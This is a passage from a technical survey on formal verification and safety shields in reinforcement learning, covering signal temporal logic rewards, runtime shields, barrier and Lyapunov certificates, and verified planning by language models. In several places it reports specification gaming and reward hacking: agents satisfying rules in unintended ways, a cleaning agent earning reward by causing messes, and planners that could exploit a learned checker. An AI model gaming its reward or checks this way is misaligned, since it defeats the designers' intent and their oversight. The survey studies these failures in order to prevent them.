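A program can't always calculate a robustness score before the recording ends. After 20 seconds, the score for "always at most 11" can't rise above 1, but it can still fall to any value. If the agent receives only a final score of −1, that score doesn't show which of its many decisions caused the failure.

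*TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) first chooses a timetable for the task. For example, it might turn "reach A and reach B within 160 steps" into "reach A at step 35 and B at step 120". The agent then earns reward at every step for getting closer to its current destination, with extra for each destination it reaches and penalties for breaking a constraint. A network that predicts success helps to find promising timetables. In five simulated environments, the method improved the success rate by 31.6 per cent on average compared with the best competing method. This version doesn't cover formulas that contain "or" or that require something to keep recurring.

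Another solution is to predict the rest of the recording. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) does this in a shield for a simulated F-16 and does not use STL in the reward. The agent controls the throttle, and the STL formula requires the airspeed to stay within 5 per cent of the commanded speed for the last 10 seconds of a one-minute run. A linear model fitted to earlier runs predicts the next airspeed. Conformal prediction adds an error band wide enough to contain 70 per cent of the errors on held-out runs. The shield searches for a throttle setting that keeps the score positive even at the worst point in the band.

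Under normal conditions, all the controllers satisfied the formula in every run. The hardest test changed the aerodynamics, capped the throttle, added noise and delays, and tightened the tolerance to 2 per cent over the last 5 seconds. In that test, the agent succeeded in 12 of 20 runs on its own, 15 with a simple limit on throttle changes, and 19 with the conformal shield. However, under normal conditions the shield took 6.3 seconds to settle at a new speed, against 2.3 for the agent alone. The shield's error band came from normal flights, so its statistical guarantee doesn't automatically extend to the hardest test. Even an STL method needs a predictive model to judge an action before it takes effect.

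### Satisfying the formula in an unintended way

STL gives each formula a precise meaning, but an agent may still satisfy a formula in a way the designer didn't want. Conditional rules are easy to satisfy this way. "If P, then Q" is equivalent to "not P, or Q", so its score is the larger of the scores for "not P" and Q, and an agent can score well by keeping P far from true. For example, a train that never opens its doors satisfies "if the doors are open, the train stands still".

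Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, constructs such a case in FrozenLake, a standard test in which an agent must cross a grid without falling into holes. The formula is written in a related logic without robustness scores, and it also requires an agent that visits a square marked "act" to visit one marked "reset" later. Two eight-move paths reach the goal, earn the same reward and satisfy the formula, but one visits both squares and the other never visits "act".

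To tell them apart, Bacchiani checks whether each path would still satisfy the formula if "reset" were impossible. The path that avoids "act" would, so the reset rule played no part in its success. This is not a problem if the designer is happy for the agent to avoid "act", as they may be. Another test is to weaken the rule, retrain the agent and compare the results, but this can mislead because both versions of the reward may have the same best policies.

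Training for formal software verification has a similar problem. In *SpecRL* (2026), a language model writes specifications for existing programs. An empty specification such as "the result satisfies *true*" always passes the verifier, so it can score higher than a meaningful attempt that fails. The training procedure therefore gives empty specifications a reward of zero.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers looked for as many different ways as possible for a simulated humanoid to walk, and classified them by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They thought a value of zero was impossible. But they had removed the rule that ended an episode when the robot fell, and it learned to drop down and push itself along on its hips with its feet almost always in the air. An STL formula that required the robot to keep its feet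 off the ground and eventually cross a line would reward the same behaviour. Requiring a minimum torso height would rule it out, but whoever wrote the formula would have to think of including it.

The recording may also show something physically impossible. Dharna and colleagues describe hide-and-seek agents that learned to "surf" on boxes because the simulator let them propel themselves without touching the ground. An STL formula such as "eventually reach the other player" would give that recording a positive score, although no real robot could repeat the move.

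## Verified safety limits with an unverified task reward

A penalty or a poor robustness score discourages unsafe behaviour but doesn't rule it out. The most common arrangement in physical control therefore uses a verified model to determine which actions the agent may take, and a hand-written task reward to determine which of those it learns to prefer. The component that enforces the limits is called a shield, though control engineers also call it a safety filter or run-time assurance.

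### The loop and its guarantee

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), Fulton and Platzer describe a loop of this kind and call it justified speculative control. It uses both monitors that ModelPlex derives from a proved model: the controller monitor for decisions and the model monitor for the physical response. For a train, one round goes as follows:

1. The program reads the train's position and speed.
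2. The model monitor compares these readings with the previous ones and the last decision. If the train moved in a way that the equations allow, the proof still applies.
3. The controller monitor tests every acceleration the agent could choose and removes those that the proof doesn't allow.
4. The agent picks one of the remaining accelerations, usually the one with the highest expected reward and sometimes another, to explore.
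5. The train moves until the next decision.
6. The agent receives the task reward and updates its estimates.

In the "speculative" part, the agent may choose any action if the check in step 2 fails, because the model no longer describes the situation.

Even when the model is right, the agent still has plenty to learn. When a train is two kilometres from a signal, the proof allows almost any acceleration but doesn't show which would save energy or keep the train on schedule.

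The safety theorem starts from a dL safety proof like the one for the train. It also assumes that the proved model is accurate, meaning that in every state, after every action the controller model allows, the environment responds in a way the differential equations allow. Under that assumption, every state the agent reaches is safe, from the first random action of training onwards. The proof's loop invariant holds throughout training because each round of learning is also a possible iteration of the proved model's loop.

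This argument does not depend on the learning algorithm or the reward, so the theorem holds for any choice of either, including a badly designed reward. But the assumption covers every state and every allowed action, so testing cannot confirm it. The model monitor can detect a violation only after the train has moved in a way that the model excludes.

### Cruise control without crashes

Fulton and Platzer tried the loop on a simulated car that follows another car, with the verified limit that the two never collide. At each decision, the follower can accelerate away from the leader, accelerate towards it or, if their speeds match, hold the gap. The agent used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected reward for every action in every state. After 100,000 training steps, Fulton and Platzer ran the learned policy from 12,848 starting states, excluding those where even full braking would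 have ended in a crash.

| Outcome | With the monitors | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | 0 | 10,492 |
| The follower drops back and loses the leader | 12,375 | 2,284 |
| Steady following | 473 | 72 |

The theorem predicts the zero crashes with the monitors. Fulton and Platzer also write that the monitors led to fewer cases of falling behind, but their table shows more than five times as many. The monitors mostly replaced crashes with cases of falling behind. Steady following became more common overall, but its share of the starts that didn't end in a crash was nearly the same, at 3.7 per cent with the monitors and 3.1 per cent without.

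Fulton and Platzer point out that a car satisfies the formal model even if it always widens the gap. The crash count was also zero after 1,000 training steps, when the agent had learned even less about following. A perfect safety record with a shield in place is therefore no evidence that an agent can do its task.

### Safe exploration from camera images

The simulator gave the cruise-control program exact positions, which a real car doesn't have. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) use images instead in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*. Before reinforcement learning starts, they train a neural network to locate the objects that matter for safety. A controller monitor derived from a KeYmaera X proof then checks each action against the positions the network finds. If an action fails the check, the program substitutes a randomly chosen safe one.

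The agent sees the whole image, so the reward can depend on things the formal model leaves out. In one game, the agent collects Xs and avoids Os. The detector only has to find the Os, so nobody has to train it to find the Xs.

Their safety theorem needs more assumptions than the earlier one. The detector must place every relevant object within a known distance *ε* of its true position, and the formal models of the agent and its surroundings must allow everything that can happen. Training must start in a safe state, and at least one safe action must always be available. The proof accounts for the detector's error by treating each obstacle as *ε* closer. A second theorem shows that a learning algorithm that would find the best policy without the shield will find the best safe policy with it.

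Hunt and colleagues compared a standard learning algorithm with and without the shield. The figures are medians over at least four training runs.

| Task | Reward without shield | Reward with shield | Unsafe actions without shield | Unsafe actions with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect Xs, avoid Os | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Follow a car | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
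| Clean up messes among obstacles | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

The cleaning task invites reward hacking by design. The agent earns reward for each mess it picks up, and when it hits an obstacle, a random number of new messes replace the obstacle. An agent can therefore earn extra reward by hitting obstacles and cleaning up the messes. The shield prevents this by blocking collisions. But neither the shielded nor the unshielded agent learned the task well, and the unshielded one ended with a slightly lower reward, so the experiment doesn't show how much a competent agent would have gained from the collisions.

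The zeros also depend on the detector, which has not been proven correct. These environments are simple two-dimensional graphics, and one picture of each object was enough to generate the training images. On a real street, a detector may miss an obstacle completely, and no choice of *ε* covers that error.

### Shields computed by simulation

Building a dL model and proving it safe takes expert work. Brorholt and colleagues instead compute their shields from a simulator. For the bouncing ball, the program divides all combinations of height and speed into small cells. It simulates each action from a grid of points in each cell and records where the ball is at the next decision. It then discards every cell that contains an unsafe state, and keeps discarding cells in which every action can lead to a discarded cell until no more qualify. The shield permits exactly the actions that keep the ball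 in the remaining cells.

A grid of points can miss a dangerous outcome, so this method gives statistical evidence, not proof. Testing found an unsafe run with two points per dimension and the coarser of two cell sizes, but none with four or more points per dimension. The test used an agent that acts at random, because a trained agent might behave too well to challenge the shield. From these runs, Brorholt and colleagues estimate with 99 per cent confidence that at least 99.9999 per cent of runs are safe. As each run lasts up to two minutes, that bound allows about one failure in four years of continuous play.

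In return, the method is fast. It computed one shield for the ball in 19 minutes, while a reachability tool, whose shield is safe by construction relative to the model, took 41 hours for the same cell size.

### What an agent learns behind a shield

A designer can switch the shield on during training or add it to a finished agent. In Brorholt and colleagues' cruise-control task, where the car should follow the one ahead as closely as possible, the average cost was 11,371 when the shield was added afterwards and 6,912 when the agent had trained with it. An agent trained without the shield may learn a plan with many forbidden actions, which the shield then has to replace, about 13 times per run in this task. Choosing the replacement actions more cleverly reduced the cost by only 5 per cent.

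*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) also found that drones performed better when the filter was already part of training. According to *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most shields added after training intervene only when the agent is about to act unsafely, and may then force it into safe but inefficient behaviour.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent with a perfect shield does as well as the best policy that never breaks the limits, if it trains to optimality behind the shield and keeps it afterwards. A perfect shield blocks an action only if the action could take the agent out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever. The designer can reuse the shield for other tasks, as long as the physics and the definition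 of failure stay the same.

Real filters only approximate a perfect one. Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car, with two tasks and five training runs for each. Before every action, one filter simulated whether the car could still stop safely. No violations occurred with this filter, and the agents earned at least as much reward as unfiltered ones. But this approach works because a stopped car counts as safe, and an aircraft in flight cannot safely stop. The other filter relied on a neural network's estimate of safety and let some violations through, though fewer than with no filter.

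A proved shield can also block too much. Qian and Mitsch's train model requires full braking as soon as the remaining distance falls to *S*, although a train that braked gently for another tenth of a second could still slow down in time. This loses only a few metres of gentle driving, but a shield based on a very cautious model could exclude the best policy altogether.

Some filters can also leave a machine stuck short of its goal. A control barrier function is a certificate that is positive in safe states, and filters based on it limit how quickly its value may fall. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, explain that such a filter can add resting points and endless loops to a controller that would otherwise reach its goal. A robot may then stop permanently in front of an obstacle without violating the limit.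 They remove these resting points and loops in simulation by tuning the controller and filter together, so far only for systems with linear equations.

Blocking unsafe actions also deprives the agent of information. Suppose a train has to brake at 2 metres per second squared or harder, and the filter replaces each unsafe action with the closest safe one. It replaces both coasting and full power with braking at 2 metres per second squared, so both earn the same reward and the agent can't learn that coasting was closer to correct. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. Hunt and colleagues chose random substitutes partly for this reason. They expected an agent to avoid unsafe actions if the results were unpredictable, but to have no reason to avoid them if the substitute was fixed.

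The usual remedy is to add a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. Markgraf and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks. With one of their two learning algorithms, it clearly helped agents balance a pendulum and a quadrotor, and slightly helped them manage a building's heating and electricity costs. It slightly hurt performance in a navigation task. The best balancing actions lie well inside the limits, so staying away from the limits doesn't hurt performance. In navigation, the shortest route past an obstacle runs along the edge of the permitted region, so the penalty discourages the agent from taking it. Even on the pendulum, a heavy penalty could badly hurt performance.

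### Relying on the shield

If a shield corrects every mistake, the agent has little reason to learn to avoid them. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents, partly to find out whether agents come to depend on the shield, and found that they sometimes do. In one task, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from another and has to dock with it at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The shield enforces a speed limit that falls as the two get closer. The table gives the success rates for one learning algorithm and one type of shield, after training with the shield on.

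| Task | Penalty when the shield intervened in training | Success with the shield | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

On a simpler task, balancing a pendulum, the agents always succeeded with or without the shield. In docking, dependence on the shield varied between agents trained with identical settings, so it was partly due to the random numbers used in training. Penalizing agents for shield interventions made dependence less likely but did not prevent it.

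In tests without a shield, the agents that most consistently performed best had trained with only a penalty for violations and no shield. Training this way is an option only where violations do no harm, as in a simulator. Hamilton and colleagues also warn that earlier comparisons often favoured the safer methods, for example by giving them easier starting positions. When they made the conditions equal, almost all the reported improvements disappeared.

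Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, compared penalties and blocking directly. Their simulated robot had to cross an area with obstacles and walls. The penalty grew with the violation and with the size of the filter's correction. They tested each agent on more than 1,000 random layouts:

| Training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Neither penalty nor filter | Not tested | 51.4% |
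| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Both | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The agent trained only with the filter did worse when tested without it than an agent that had never had one. Nearly all the learning came from the penalty, since adding the filter to training raised success in tests without it by less than a percentage point. The filter made training safer and made the agent's performance afterward depend less on what it had learned.

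Yang and colleagues then trained a humanoid robot with both methods and ran it without a filter, because noisy sensors make a filter hard to use on real hardware. The robot avoided obstacles even when operators commanded it to walk into them, and it climbed stairs with steps 30 centimetres high. But there is no guarantee without the filter. In the simpler simulation, the agent trained with both methods still failed in about 7 per cent of layouts when it ran without one.

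A reward designed for stability doesn't replace a shield. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the agent chooses both a control action and how long to wait before the next one. Its reward uses a Lyapunov function, a certificate that measures distance from a stable state. Without the shield, the agent visited a much wider range of states and earned less reward per step.

In an extreme case from that paper, a variant with a fixed waiting time, the shield intervened on 80.6 per cent of the pendulum's steps, and the system behaved like a conventional controller. A success rate alone would not reveal this, so designers also need to record how often the shield intervenes.

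An agent's reliance on a shield does no harm while the shield stays on and works. The theorem by Oh and colleagues even requires the same filter in training and operation. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), agents train behind a learned filter so that they "cooperate with the filter" and choose strategies that rarely trigger it.

The shield may rely on a wrong model. Suppose one agent drives a train at full power until the shield brakes, while another, which also has a shield but was penalised in training for triggering it, begins braking 100 metres earlier. On a dry rail, both trains stop before the signal. If wet leaves reduce the braking rate, the shield underestimates the stopping distance, but the second train has an extra 100 metres in which to stop. Penalising interventions can therefore provide some protection against errors in the model, although nobody has proved how much.

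### What remains open to hacking

A shield stops a reward hack only if the hack breaks a limit. Suppose an agent driving a train earns a point each time it stops at a platform. It can repeatedly stop and roll forward one metre without coming near a signal. Each action passes the controller monitor because the formal model doesn't include the number of stops.

The shield's protection can be narrow. In the cleaning task, the shield prevents the agent from creating messes by hitting obstacles because the designers listed those obstacles as hazards. If the room also contained an unlisted vase, the agent could knock it over and earn reward for picking up the pieces, and the proof would still be valid. Reward hacking then depends on what the designer left out of the specification, as it does with temporal-logic rewards.

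Still, separating safety limits from the reward makes mistakes in the reward less dangerous. Hunt and colleagues give the example of a reward that has to balance a pedestrian's life against battery efficiency, which is extremely hard to get right. With a shield, avoiding pedestrians becomes a safety limit, and the reward only has to cover battery efficiency. A badly chosen reward may then waste electricity or annoy passengers, but it can't lead the car to run someone over as long as the model is right.

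Even an accurate task reward may not be enough to make the agent useful. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), shielding helped agents earn high rewards early in a grid world with lava, because they wasted less time on fatal mistakes and the safe routes also led to the goal. In Fulton and Platzer's cruise control, most of the behavior the shield allowed was useless, and the agent had not yet learned to find the useful part. The simplest example of safe but useless behavior is standing still. If an agent is penalized for using energy at every step and rewarded only on arrival, it may learn not to move before it ever finds the destination.

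### Why safety is easier to formalise than usefulness

Safety limits often concern a few measurable quantities and have to hold at every moment. For example, whether a train is before a signal depends only on its position, and a proof can use a loop invariant to establish that the train stays before the signal, one round at a time. Whether a journey was useful depends on the whole trip and on how much punctuality, energy and comfort matter to different people, so there is usually no single number at which a service becomes good enough.

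A safety proof can also assume the weakest braking rate, which was 0.4 metres per second squared in the earlier example. No single rate is a similarly cautious choice for usefulness, because a timetable based on 0.4 makes every journey slower than necessary, and one based on the normal rate of 0.8 fails in wet weather.

One of Brorholt and colleagues' industrial examples suits this division well. A pump supplies oil to a tank, and a machine draws oil from it in a pattern that repeats every 20 seconds with random variations. The volume must stay between a minimum and a maximum, so the safety specification is two inequalities on one number. The task reward favours a low volume, which reduces wear. With a fine enough grid of cells, the program took between half an hour and five and a half hours to find a usable shield, depending on how many points it simulated, and tests found no violations.

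The limits also prevent the agent from doing nothing, because the machine would empty the tank if the pump stayed off. Staying within the limits accomplishes most of the task. If the reward is badly chosen, the equipment may wear out sooner, but the tank won't overflow or run dry.

Lifting a bag without spilling its contents is much harder to divide in this way. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a robot arm attempts this task using camera images. Nobody has a practical formula for when loose contents will spill from a flexible bag, so the usual approach is to train a classifier on examples that people have labelled as failures. A filter built this way prevented spilling, but it also stopped the robot from lifting the bag. The classifier distinguishes failure from success but gives little indication of how close an action is to failure until the last moment. The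 paper's method is therefore designed to learn a safety margin that changes smoothly, so that the filter can correct a lift without stopping it. That margin is still learned from examples, so the safety limit in this task is unverified, like the reward.

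## Rewards for passing a check of the whole controller or plan

A shield corrects one action at a time for as long as the machine runs. The alternative is to check the finished controller once, before it acts, in every situation the model covers. A controller that passes needs no shield as long as the model is right, and a failure can guide further training. Researchers use this approach with neural networks that control machines and with the step-by-step plans that language models write for robots and cars.

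### Three kinds of certificate

A direct check would have to follow the controller from every starting state into the unlimited future. A certificate avoids this by turning a claim about the whole future into a condition on the next step or moment. The main kinds are:

| Certificate | Condition | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier function *h* | rate of change of *h* ≥ −*αh*, wherever *h* ≥ 0 | A machine that starts where *h* ≥ 0 stays there |
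| Lyapunov function *V* | *V*(next state) ≤ (1 − *κ*) *V*(state), with *V* zero at the target and positive elsewhere | The machine settles at the target |
| Supermartingale *V* | average of *V*(next state) ≤ *V*(state) − *ε*, until the machine reaches its goal | The machine probably reaches its goal before anything unsafe happens |

The constants *α*, *κ* and *ε* are positive. The first two conditions follow *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on software that verifies neural networks.

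A barrier function can decrease, but only more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. The loop invariant in the train proof gives one, *h* = 2*B*(*e* − *p*) − (*v*² − *d*²), which stays constant under full braking. A Lyapunov function with *κ* = 0.1 shrinks by at least 10 per cent per step. The condition only has to hold in a region that the machine can't leave.

Supermartingales suit machines that face random disturbances, such as gusts of wind. A supermartingale's value, *V*, may rise after an unlucky gust but has to fall on average. If *V* is never negative, is at most 1 at the start and is at least 100 in every unsafe state, the chance of reaching an unsafe state before the goal is at most 1 in 100.

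### Training a controller and its certificate together

Writing a certificate by hand for a neural controller is usually hopeless, so a second network can learn it. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, train the two networks as follows:

1. The controller learns to imitate a conventional controller, designed for a simplified version of the machine's equations. Starting from random settings often fails.
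2. The certificate network learns a function *V* that falls under this controller.
3. Both networks train together. At each sampled state, the penalty is max(0, *V*(next state) − *V*(state) + *δ*), the amount by which *V* misses the required fall *δ*.
4. Every ten rounds, a search program starts from random states, looks for the worst violations nearby and adds them to the training data.
5. A verifier checks every state in the chosen region. If it finds counterexamples, they join the training data and the process returns to step 3.

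The penalty acts as a reward. Because the model's equations are known, it also gives the richer feedback that Zhou and colleagues got from their power-flow model. The search in step 4 is quick but can miss violations, whereas the verifier is slow but covers the whole region.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli also build some of their certificate networks so that *V* is positive everywhere except at the target, so they only have to verify that *V* falls. They tested the method on an inverted pendulum and a path-tracking system. The guarantee is a proof relative to the equations. It leaves out a small neighbourhood of the target, where the fall is too small to verify numerically, so it doesn't show that the machine settles exactly at the target.

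A pole that leans by *x* degrees shows the loop in one dimension. Left alone, the lean grows by half at every step, and a motor can correct it by up to 4 degrees:

*next x = 1.5x + u*

The certificate is *V* = |*x*|, and the controller should work for every lean up to 5 degrees in either direction. Suppose the first controller was trained only on leans of 1 and 2 degrees, and corrects by the full lean up to a maximum of 2 degrees. A lean of 1 becomes 0.5 and a lean of 2 becomes 1, so the controller works on its training data. The search then tests a lean of 5 degrees, which grows to 7.5 − 2 = 5.5.

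With that counterexample in the data, the controller learns to correct by 0.8*x*. A lean of 5 now becomes 3.5. In general the next lean is 0.7*x*, so *V* falls by 30 per cent per step from any starting point in the range, and the check passes.

A verifier can't simplify a neural network with school algebra like this, so it works with ranges. For leans between 2 and 3 degrees, 1.5*x* is at most 4.5 and the correction is at least 1.6, so the next lean is at most 2.9. That isn't below 2, so the result is inconclusive and the verifier cuts the range into quarters. Between 2 and 2.25 degrees, the next lean is at most 3.375 − 1.6 = 1.775, which is below 2, and the other three quarters pass in the same way. The software that Li and colleagues describe uses tighter bounds and processes tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. If time runs out, it returns "unknown".

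If the designer had asked for leans of up to 10 degrees, no amount of training would have helped, because at 9 degrees even the full correction of 4 leaves a lean of 9.5. The loop would keep producing counterexamples until somebody stopped it or chose a smaller region, since a counterexample doesn't show whether the controller is badly trained or the task is impossible.

### Checking a network against a dL proof

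Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, don't need to learn a certificate, because they start from a finished dL proof. ModelPlex turns the proved model into a controller monitor, and the network has to satisfy one condition for every input:

*if the loop invariant holds, the network's action satisfies the controller monitor*

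For the train, this means that the network chooses an acceleration the proof allows whenever it is still possible to brake in time. The original proof then covers the network too, for journeys of any length. Engineers can retrain the network without redoing the dL proof.

Monitors contain terms such as *v*², but fast network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore enclose each curve between straight lines, run a standard verifier and test every apparent counterexample against the exact formula. For networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, the method reports a violation exactly when one exists. It also groups cases to reduce the number of queries. For aircraft collision avoidance, it needed about 19,000 queries, while simple rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion.

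Teuber and colleagues first tried the method on adaptive cruise control, with networks of 128 and 256 units. Each analysis took between 47 seconds and 5 minutes. The larger network chose unsafe actions for about 3 per cent of its inputs, and some of these led to crashes. The researchers then resumed reinforcement learning, starting about 13 per cent of the training runs in the regions where the verifier had found counterexamples. After two rounds, the verifier proved the network safe except when the gap between the cars was below 0.08, on a scale that runs to 100, and their speeds were nearly equal. An emergency brake could handle those cases. The counterexamples improved the controller by changing where training runs started, so the verifier's result did not have to be part of the reward.

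The harder test checked neural networks that give ACAS X-style collision-avoidance advisories. Each network has 270 ReLU units and is used after one particular previous advisory. The networks had to meet a condition taken from the safe regions of Jeannin and colleagues. The check covered intruders in level flight, 6 to 40 seconds before a possible near collision.

| Previous advisory | Result | Time for the full check | Counterexample regions | Time to the first |
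|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 21 minutes | None | – |
| Do not descend | Safe | 17 minutes | None | – |
| Descend at 1,500 feet per minute | Unsafe | 5.5 hours | 49,428 | 2 minutes |
| Climb at 1,500 | Unsafe | 5.2 hours | 34,658 | 5 minutes |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | Unsafe | 4.1 hours | 5,360 | 58 minutes |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | Unsafe | 4.9 hours | 11,323 | 22 minutes |
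| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | Unsafe | 3.7 hours | 5,259 | 83 minutes |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | Unsafe | 4.5 hours | 7,846 | 32 minutes |

In one counterexample, the pilot is following an advisory to climb when the network's advisory reverses to a descent, and a near collision follows 6 seconds later. Two networks were proved safe, but only under narrow conditions. The proofs leave out the moments when the network's output is "clear of conflict", and a partial search with climbing and descending intruders found counterexamples for those two networks as well.

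A third controller, which steered a simulated airship in wind, performed very well on average, but the verifier proved it unsafe in large parts of its range because it failed in certain unlikely gusts. Teuber and colleagues found this weakness only through verification.

### Statistical checks of simulated runs

A walking humanoid robot is too complicated for these proofs. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) keeps the loop of training and counterexamples but replaces the proof with random sampling in a simulator.

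The training method is an evolution strategy, which makes small random changes to the controller's network, simulates the results and moves the network towards the changes that did better. The goal is to make the controller's lowest score across a list of scenarios as high as possible, with no safety violations in any of them. A checking program then draws new random scenarios. Any scenario in which the controller breaks a safety rule or scores below the level claimed for it joins the list, and training resumes. When the check finds no more failures, it provides a statistical guarantee, with 99 per cent confidence, that the controller fails in at most 1 per cent of scenarios.

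A controller that failed in 1 per cent of scenarios would have less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 459 random ones in a row. Curcio and colleagues required well over 1,000 consecutive successes. They write that their humanoid never falls, whatever its starting position, but the bound on its failure rate still allows one fall in every hundred runs. That may be good enough for a walking robot in a laboratory, but it would be catastrophic for a train. Halving the permitted failure rate roughly doubles the number of runs needed.

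The method still scored well on the humanoid, with a guaranteed score of 12,240, while the best competing method averaged 11,888 with no guarantee. It did less well on a four-legged robot, with 6,505 against 10,133. Curcio and colleagues also ran the safety part of the check on 25 published controllers, and only six passed. Their own controllers still passed after retraining with 1 per cent random noise on sensors and motors, though most of the guaranteed scores were lower.

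The humanoid took 16.6 hours of computing on up to 1,000 processors, or roughly 10,900 hours on one, while the competing methods took 5 to 20 hours on a single graphics processor. Curcio and colleagues have not yet tested whether the guarantees hold on real hardware. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) applies the same combination of evolution and sampling to robots that must react very quickly, and its guarantees are also probabilistic.

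### Plans that language models write

A plan such as "wait for the green light, check for pedestrians, turn right" has only a few steps, so software can check it exhaustively. *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) used such checks to train the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 to write better driving plans.

The language model first describes the steps in ordinary English. It then rewrites them with a fixed vocabulary of observations, such as "car from left", and four actions: stop, turn left, turn right and go straight. A program converts the result into an automaton, a diagram of stages with rules for moving between them. People supply a second automaton, which describes how traffic lights, cars and pedestrians can change at a junction. A program called a model checker then tests the plan against 15 traffic rules by exploring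 every sequence of events the two automata allow together.

Training uses pairs of plans for the same task and makes the model more likely to write plans like the one in each pair that satisfies more rules. With about 3,000 such pairs, the share of rules satisfied rose from 60 per cent to over 90 per cent.

One counterexample from the model checker exposed a flaw that a human reader could easily miss. An early plan for turning right waited for a green light, checked for cars from the left, then checked for pedestrians and turned. While the car is checking for pedestrians, the light can change back to red and another car can arrive from the left, but the plan does not include another check of either before the turn. The plan that the model wrote after training did not have this flaw.

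The rules are easier to satisfy than they look. One requires the car to stop *eventually* if there is a pedestrian, but sets no deadline, so stopping after hitting the pedestrian would count. A car that stops and never moves again satisfies all five rules that Yang and colleagues give as examples. Scoring a plan by the number of rules it satisfies also gives each rule the same weight, so a plan that breaks only the rule about pedestrians ranks above a plan that breaks two minor ones.

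Later work has changed both the check and the way it enters training:

- *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (2024) proves that plans which satisfy the safety rules separately also satisfy them when a robot combines them, so nobody has to check the longer plan from scratch. Training on verified programs improved the probability of a compliant plan by 30 per cent.
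- *LAD-VF* (2025) uses the share of rules violated as a penalty, so breaking 3 rules out of 15 costs 0.2. The method adjusts the instructions given to the language model and leaves the model itself unchanged.
- *RepV* (2025) trains a network to predict whether a plan obeys rules in plain English. It is right more than 90 per cent of the time, and its feedback made 10 to 20 per cent more plans compliant. The guarantee is only probabilistic, and a planner that trains against a learned checker could learn to exploit its mistakes, as chatbots do with reward models.

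Robot plans can also be checked using PDDL, a standard language for describing what each action requires and changes. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) uses VAL, an established program for checking PDDL plans, in the reinforcement learning loop. VAL checks that every action is possible when its turn comes and that the plan reaches the goal. A robot that stands still therefore fails, which avoids the loophole in the traffic rules, but the reward can stay at "fail" for a long time.

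*SLoSa* (2026) gives the planner more to learn from by sorting each failure into exactly one category and using that category in the reward. For example, a plan to put down a cup that the robot isn't holding violates a precondition. A plan that the robot could carry out but that breaks a safety constraint is a safety violation. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) also uses fine-grained rewards, which come from reward machines. It reports high success with few safety violations, including on problems that were not in its training data.

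### The cost of a verdict

A pass-or-fail verdict on a whole controller is as crude a training signal as a true-or-false monitor, so most of the methods above add information such as the size of the violation, a counterexample or the number of rules satisfied. But partial credit can mislead, because a controller that is unsafe for 3 per cent of its inputs may be worse than one that is unsafe for 10 per cent if the machine receives inputs from that 3 per cent most of the time.

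Full checks are also slow. Checking an unsafe collision-avoidance network took 4.6 hours on average, whereas Qian and Mitsch's monitor needs a few subtractions per decision. At that rate, running a full check after each of 1,000 training updates would take more than six months. During training, a check can stop at the first counterexample, which took between 2 and 83 minutes to find, but a nearly safe controller has few counterexamples left.

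The computation needed also rises steeply with the size of the system. Cutting the pole's range into pieces a tenth of a degree wide gives 100 pieces. A machine with two such quantities needs 10,000, and one with six needs a trillion. Clever splitting helps, but Teuber and colleagues considered 270 units close to the limit for checks over a network's entire input range, and comparable methods for unlimited time had not exceeded about 30. Sampling avoids this growth because the number of runs depends only on the failure rate and confidence the designer wants, but it provides little information about failures rarer than that rate.

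The verdict applies only to the model, however much computing goes into the check. If the real pole is top-heavy and its lean grows by 90 per cent per step instead of 50, the controller that passed the check turns a lean of *x* into 1.9*x* − 0.8*x* = 1.1*x*, and the pole falls over. The driving plans also depend on their models. The model checker treats every action as successful, so a car that chooses "stop" counts as stopped even if the real road is icy. Yang and colleagues argue that their guarantees hold on real roads because an object detector was about equally accurate on simulated and real images. But the detector still makes errors in both settings, and its accuracy doesn't show whether the brakes will stop the car.

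## Language models as authors of physical models and proofs

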